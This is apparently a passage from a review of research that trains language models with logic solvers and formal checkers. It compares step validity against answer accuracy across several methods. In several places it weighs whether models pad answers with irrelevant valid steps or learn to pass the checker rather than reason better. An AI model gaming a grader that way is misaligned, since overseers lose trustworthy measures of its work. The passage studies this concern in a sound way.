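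Finally, a program starts from the answer and follows the cited steps back to the premises. Only steps on that path earn credit for a right answer. Valid steps off the path still earn their own reward, and the training gives these step rewards three times the weight of the answer. A model could therefore pad its response with true but irrelevant deductions, but responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at about 355 tokens, the same as before training, while PRoSFI's averaged 646.

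Reasoning improved more in some models than in others. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of steps that follow from their sources rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, while the share that also fit the rule the model named for them rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. Naming the right rule makes a proof easier to check, but most of this gain came from better labelling of steps rather than better deduction. GLM-Z1-9B improved on every measure. Its share of right answers rose from 71.8% to 89.3%, and the share of its steps that follow from their sources rose from 82.6% to 95.0%.

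These experiments also cast some doubt on PRoSFI. Chen and colleagues had not released their code, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of the methods they compared with Proof-R1, including PRoSFI, had more than 68.1% of steps pass Z3's check, barely above the untrained model's 67.6%. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used smaller batches, trained only a small set of added weights and counted single steps instead of whole answers. Still, the large gain Chen and colleagues found may depend on details of the training.

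### Can a model learn to check itself?

PRoSFI, SPRING and Proof-R1 need a solver during training but not afterwards. LogicTrack tries to teach a model to do the checking itself. Hu and colleagues collected about 6,000 training examples from LogicTrack's runs. Many contain a step the system rejected, then a special marker meaning "go back", then a continuation that passed. A model trained on these can produce the marker and redo a step without a solver.

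The three models they trained gave many more right answers than before:

| Model | Untrained | With LogicTrack's solver | Trained, no solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 71.2% |

The models' steps did not get better, though. When the published results are weighted by the number of questions, the share of steps that failed LogicTrack's check rose from about 42% to 45% for Llama, from 38% to 47% for Mistral, and from 44% to 47% for Qwen. The Qwen figures leave out one benchmark on which the untrained model wrote no steps. Hu and colleagues report that training improved the quality of steps, but their measure multiplies the share of verified steps by whether the answer is right, so it rises even when only the answers improve.

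Some of the gain in answers may come from practice on the same kinds of question, since most of the training examples came from the same datasets as the test. None of the training examples came from SARA, the tax-law set. On that set, Llama improved from 53% to 63%, Qwen gained one point, and Mistral fell from 60% to 52%.

The backtracking examples seem to have helped: a version of Qwen trained without them had more failed steps on every benchmark. But the model can also backtrack when it has made no error. In one printed example, the premises include that Sally is a "yumpus" and that no yumpus is opaque, and the question is whether Sally is bitter. The model writes that she is not opaque, which follows from the premises but is irrelevant to the question, then goes back and takes a more direct route.

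Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT's verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate reasoning chains that passed and to prefer the better-verified chain in a pair. The model then produced logically consistent chains 18% more often, and its accuracy on legal and biomedical questions stayed level or improved. The 18% is a relative gain, so if a model started at 20%, it would reach 23.6%.

### Scores from a different judge

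If training has improved a model's reasoning, its scores should also rise when the grader played no part in the training. LogicTrack's results don't show this because the same pair, GPT-4o-mini and Z3, built the training data and graded the trained models.

Zhang and colleagues also rechecked their results with two other SMT solvers, cvc5 and veriT, and with Isabelle. All three gave the same pass rates as Z3. GPT-5.5 judged 2,000 steps without seeing Z3's verdicts and agreed with the solvers on 99.7% of the steps they had settled. These results make it very unlikely that the trained model had learned to exploit a quirk of Z3. But every check used the same formulas, so none could detect a mismatch between the formulas and the model's English reasoning.

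After training on ProverQA's program-generated puzzles, Qwen3-8B also did better on FOLIO's human-written ones. The share of its steps that were valid rose from 64.5% to 82.6%, and from 63.2% to 86.2% among steps using kinds of rule absent from the training. The test had only 51 problems, but memorising patterns from ProverQA would probably not have produced this much improvement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers improved but its steps again did not, with right answers on FOLIO rising from 49.7% to 62.8% while valid steps stayed at 69%.

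The most convincing evidence would come from people who judged the English reasoning from before and after training without knowing which was which. If the training checker's pass rate rose by 30 points and the readers' by 25, the model would have learned mostly to reason better, whereas a rise of only 5 points in the readers' rate would mean it had learned mostly to pass the checker. Among these studies, Chen and colleagues' hand check of 20 answers comes closest, but it was designed to test the judge.
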